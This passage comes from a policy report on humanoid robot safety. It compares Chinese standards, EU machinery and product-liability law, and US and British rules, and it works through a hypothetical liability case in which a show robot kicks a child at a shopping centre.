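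The August 2026 plan outlines future work. Xinhua reports that the industry ministry wants more than 200 companies to be promoting and applying the standards by 2028. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) reports that an earlier outline, from February, included a part on safety and ethics.

The six standards from October contain specific numbers. The government had approved them for drafting by April 2025, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025), so they will have taken about two years to come into force. Anhuinews' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026) describes them as "recommended", meaning companies can choose whether to follow them.

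The most relevant limit is a suggested maximum speed of 0.5 metres a second for a humanoid approaching a person. It is a suggestion in a voluntary standard, so Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) overstates it by calling it a safety red line. The limit is still useful because a 35-kilogram robot carries about 4 joules of energy at that speed, compared with 70 at the G1's top walking speed of 2 metres a second. However, the article describes it as a limit on walking speed, so a humanoid that stands still and kicks at 5 metres a second would comply with it.

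Most of the other numbers in the article measure competence. The robot must update its body readings at least 200 times a second, be able to walk at 1 metre a second or faster on flat ground, and succeed in at least 90% of its attempts to pick up rigid objects. 鄂磊, whose centre led the drafting of the part on motion control, says a humanoid with slower readings can barely move. These figures will help buyers compare robots, but a robot could meet all of them without being able to detect a child beside its foot.

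Under the science ministry's guidelines, developers should build in ways for a person to step in, take over, and suspend or end what the robot is doing, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). For a humanoid, "end" needs a more exact definition, because stopping everything at once makes it fall over.

Only the December proposal could eventually bind makers. 工业和信息化部's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), a notice from China's industry ministry, opens plans for nine mandatory standards to comment from 3 to 9 December. They include one each on mechanical safety, electrical safety and ethical design. unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準* (2026) notes that the ministry has published project plans, not finished standards or standards in force.

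Drafters have 18 months to write each standard, according to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026). If the ministry approves the projects in January 2027, the texts would be due around July 2028, and companies would probably have some time after that to comply.

Press coverage has concentrated on the ethics standard, which would limit emotional companionship and make users confirm any intimate touch. Global Times reports that it would also define the responsibilities of developers, manufacturers and operators, and give each robot a unique, tamper-proof identifier. These provisions would be the most useful to an injured bystander. Head Topics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots* reports that Unitree, Agibot and UBTech helped to draft the standard. Makers know the machines best, but if they also help write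 the mechanical standard, someone should represent bystanders in the drafting.

A separate draft on identification codes may take effect sooner. The industry ministry published it on 6 November, and it would apply to every type of robot, according to IThome's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见* (2026). By May, a registration scheme had already given codes to more than 28,000 humanoids. The draft relies on a recommended standard for the code's format. IThome explains that a recommended standard becomes binding in practice when an official rule refers to it. The ministry could make the 0.5-metre limit binding in the same way, without waiting for the nine new standards.

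### European Union law

Europe has no law written for humanoids, but two general laws are about to change. The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires makers to assess a machine's risks, design against them, document the work and attach the CE mark.

Several of its safety requirements suit robots in public spaces. An autonomous mobile machine must either work inside a protected zone or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a risk. Designers must also consider contact between people and machines that share a space, including the stress this causes. If software that evolves through machine learning performs a safety function, an outside body must assess it, and the machine must record its safety decisions and keep the data for a year.

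The Regulation requires that machines be stable enough not to fall over in use and that a power failure not create a danger. A humanoid's maker would have to argue that active balancing, padding and an empty space around the robot together meet those requirements. It is also unclear whether a balance policy that stopped learning before the robot was sold counts as "self-evolving". If it does not, the maker could avoid the outside assessment that applies to self-evolving software.

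The Regulation also excludes weapons, as well as equipment made specifically for fairgrounds and amusement parks. A general-purpose humanoid hired for a fair should still be covered, because its maker did not build it specifically for that use.

When the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, links the ISO 13482 revision to both the old Directive and the new Regulation, but the presumption applies only once the Commission has cited the revision. Until then, makers have to justify their designs point by point.

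The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) governs liability after an injury. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that enter the market after that date. The humanoids already in shops and theme parks therefore stay under the old rules from 1985.

Under both sets of rules, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The new Directive makes three changes that matter for robots. Software counts as a product, so its supplier can be liable. A court can order a company to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible. The court must also presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose that evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.

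A victim who can show that a robot broke a mandatory safety rule therefore no longer has to explain to the court how a neural network produced the kick. Breaching a voluntary standard does not trigger that presumption, although a court may still take the standard into account.

### The United States and Britain

In the United States, most claims would rely on state law. A company that sells a defective, unreasonably dangerous product is generally liable for injuries the product causes, and anyone who carelessly hurts another person can be sued for negligence. Federal workplace rules protect employees but not spectators.

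Delivery robots are an exception, because many states have passed laws specifically about them. These laws mostly give the robots access to pavements, and their limits can be generous. Pennsylvania's 2020 law allows a robot of 550 pounds (about 250 kilograms) to travel at 12 miles an hour (5.4 metres a second) in pedestrian areas. At that speed, it has about 3,600 joules of kinetic energy, more than 70 times as much as a Starship robot at its top speed. The speed is also well above the highest used in the crash tests with child dummies. The law does not require operators to run their robots more slowly, though they may well do so.

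Two American bills would change parts of this. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would help people injured by faulty software by treating AI systems as products and letting people sue over them in federal court. A Massachusetts bill from 2023, which the robot maker Boston Dynamics supported, would ban the manufacture and sale of robots fitted with weapons, with some exceptions. It is aimed at machines built to harm, so it probably wouldn't cover a humanoid that kicks with its own foot.

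Britain relies on older general laws. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but it predates modern software and does not clearly cover a program supplied separately from a machine. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires businesses to protect the public as well as staff, so far as is reasonably practicable, and inspectors can prosecute businesses that don't. The 1974 Act is probably the strongest British rule for a robot show, because it applies before anyone gets hurt.

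The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets British ministers set new product rules without another act of Parliament, so they could regulate humanoids fairly quickly. The Law Commission began a review of product liability in 2025.

### Duties to report an injury

Nobody knows how often humanoids hurt people, partly because the reporting duties were written for other purposes.

British employers and others responsible for a workplace must report a work-related accident if a member of the public goes straight from the scene to hospital for treatment. A kick like the one in Xiangyang would therefore probably be reportable there. In the United States, makers and sellers of consumer products must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning that a defect could create a substantial hazard. EU law places a similar duty on makers whose products cause accidents.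 The American and European duties concern consumer products, so they may not cover a humanoid sold only to professional show companies.

Driverless cars are already subject to a stricter system. Since 2021, the American road-safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and it publishes the data. No comparable public record exists for humanoids.

A useful incident report for a robot could be short. It would give the model, the software version, the injury, where the logs are, and whether a script, a learned controller or a person was in control. Companies would also need to report how many hours their robots spent among the public, because ten kicks in 1,000 hours of shows call for a very different response than ten in a million hours.

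### A rented humanoid in a shopping centre

In an imaginary case set in an EU country in the summer of 2027, a shopping centre hires an events company for a children's day. The events company rents a new humanoid robot and an operator from a rental firm, and the robot performs a martial-arts routine written by a separate software company. A rope keeps spectators 1.5 metres away. A five-year-old ducks under it, and the robot kicks her and breaks her jaw. She has not attacked anyone, so none of the companies can rely on self-defence law.

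Her parents could bring claims against five companies on her behalf:

| Company | Main basis of the claim | Evidence the family needs |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Defective robot | Logs, test results, the manual, reports of earlier kicks |
| Software supplier | Defective program | Installed version, motion file, any check for people |
| Rental firm, for its operator | Carelessness | Remote-control log, training records, video of where the operator was looking |
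| Events company | Careless planning | Risk assessment, floor plan, contract, staffing |
| Shopping centre | Failure to protect visitors | What it knew and how it checked the contractors |

The maker would probably point to a warning in its manual to keep people at a safe distance. The warning would help its defence, but a court would also ask how the maker could expect people to use the robot. If the maker marketed the robot for shows, it could foresee a child getting within reach. If the maker is outside the EU, the family can claim against the importer instead.

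The maker's liability also depends on what it could have done to prevent the harm. A robot can be built to stop when someone comes too close, though nobody has shown that this works reliably around crowds. The family's case would be much stronger if the maker had measured dangerous forces in its own tests, as Robert Gruendel says he did at Figure AI, and still sold the robot without limits on its kicks.

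The software company can no longer argue that a program is not a product. Its best defence might be that the rental firm changed the routine, because a firm that substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control takes on a maker's liability for it. An employee who speeds up a kick to please the crowd could therefore make the rental firm liable as a maker, in addition to any other liability it has.

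The claim against the operator is the easiest to understand but may be hard to prove without training records, which the family in Xiangyang could not get. In the imaginary case, a court could order the rental firm to hand over those records. The remote's log would show whether the operator chose the kick after the girl ducked under the rope, and the video would show whether there was time to stop the kick.

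The rope is a serious problem for the events company. By the earlier calculation, a robot that takes 1.5 seconds to stop needs 4.5 metres of clear space from a walking adult and 6.6 metres from a running child. No law sets such a distance for shows, but negligence law requires the company to act as a reasonable organiser would, and an organiser who invites children should expect one of them to go under a rope.

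The shopping centre is a less direct cause of the incident. It would have a fairly good defence if it had chosen an experienced contractor, read the risk assessment and checked the insurance. The defence would be weaker if its own guards had seen children under the rope all morning. English law makes a similar distinction. Under the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957, occupiers must expect children to be less careful than adults, but they may not be liable for a contractor's faulty work if they took reasonable care in choosing and checking the contractor.

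The strongest claim could depend on what the robot's logs show. If the kick was scripted, the software and the size of the empty space around the robot matter most. If a button press triggered it, that suggests the operator is responsible. If the robot threw out a leg to stay upright, that suggests the maker is responsible, unless the events company had put the robot on a wet floor. If a program classified the girl as an opponent, its supplier would have to explain why the program could select a kick at all around children.

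Under the new Directive, companies liable for the same damage are each liable for all of it. If the court awards €60,000 and finds both the maker and the software company liable, the girl can collect the full sum from either one, and the two companies can argue about their shares afterwards. If a defect in the robot contributed to the kick, the maker cannot reduce what it owes her by showing that the operator also made a mistake.

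The same case would be harder in England, where the family has no equivalent presumption of a defect and would need an expert to explain the software. In the United States, broad disclosure rules would help them get the logs, but the cost and outcome would vary from state to state. In all these places, the rental firm could accidentally destroy the best evidence by restarting the robot and overwriting the logs before anyone asked for them.

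### Binding rules now or test methods first

The best argument for waiting to regulate is that a premature rule can cause injuries. If a government required humanoids to have the power-cutting button required in factories, for example, the robots would collapse when someone pressed it in an emergency. Novanta raises the milder concern that overly prescriptive requirements could hold back better designs.

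Some test methods are missing. Nobody has established how often a humanoid's balanced stop fails, and the pain limits for factory robots contain no values for children. A regulator could set an arbitrary limit, but a robot that met it would not necessarily be safe. In August 2026, China began drafting national standards for testing humanoids, according to Securities Times' *人形机器人试验方法系列国家标准编制工作启动* (2026).

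Waiting also carries a risk, because the number of robots performing for audiences could grow quickly. China expects to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. Even if production stopped growing, it would make about 140,000 more before May 2028, when ISO hopes to publish a standard that will not apply to shows. If a third of those went into entertainment, as in the first half of 2026, more than 45,000 of them would perform for audiences.

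Many useful rules do not depend on the missing tests. A government could require the following now for any humanoid performing in public:

- a solid barrier at a distance calculated from the robot's stopping time, reach and height;
- a trained operator with a remote stop that leaves the robot standing;
- no kicks or punches outside that barrier;
- insurance that covers spectators;
- logs that the operator must preserve after an injury, and a report to a public authority.

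An inspector could check most of these items with a tape measure and a folder of documents. They would cost little for a company that already runs its shows carefully. The stopping time is the weakest item because the maker would have to supply it until an agreed test exists. A cautious regulator could therefore assume 1.5 seconds unless the maker proves a shorter time.

Regulators should wait for test methods before they limit contact force, certify stops or approve robots to walk freely through crowds. Until those methods exist, a regulator could keep humanoids that can hurt a child behind barriers and let slower, softer machines mix with the public. This would delay some promising uses, such as a humanoid guide that walks beside visitors, by a year or two. Companies that stage robot shows would lose less, because a martial-arts routine looks much the same from behind a barrier five metres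 away.
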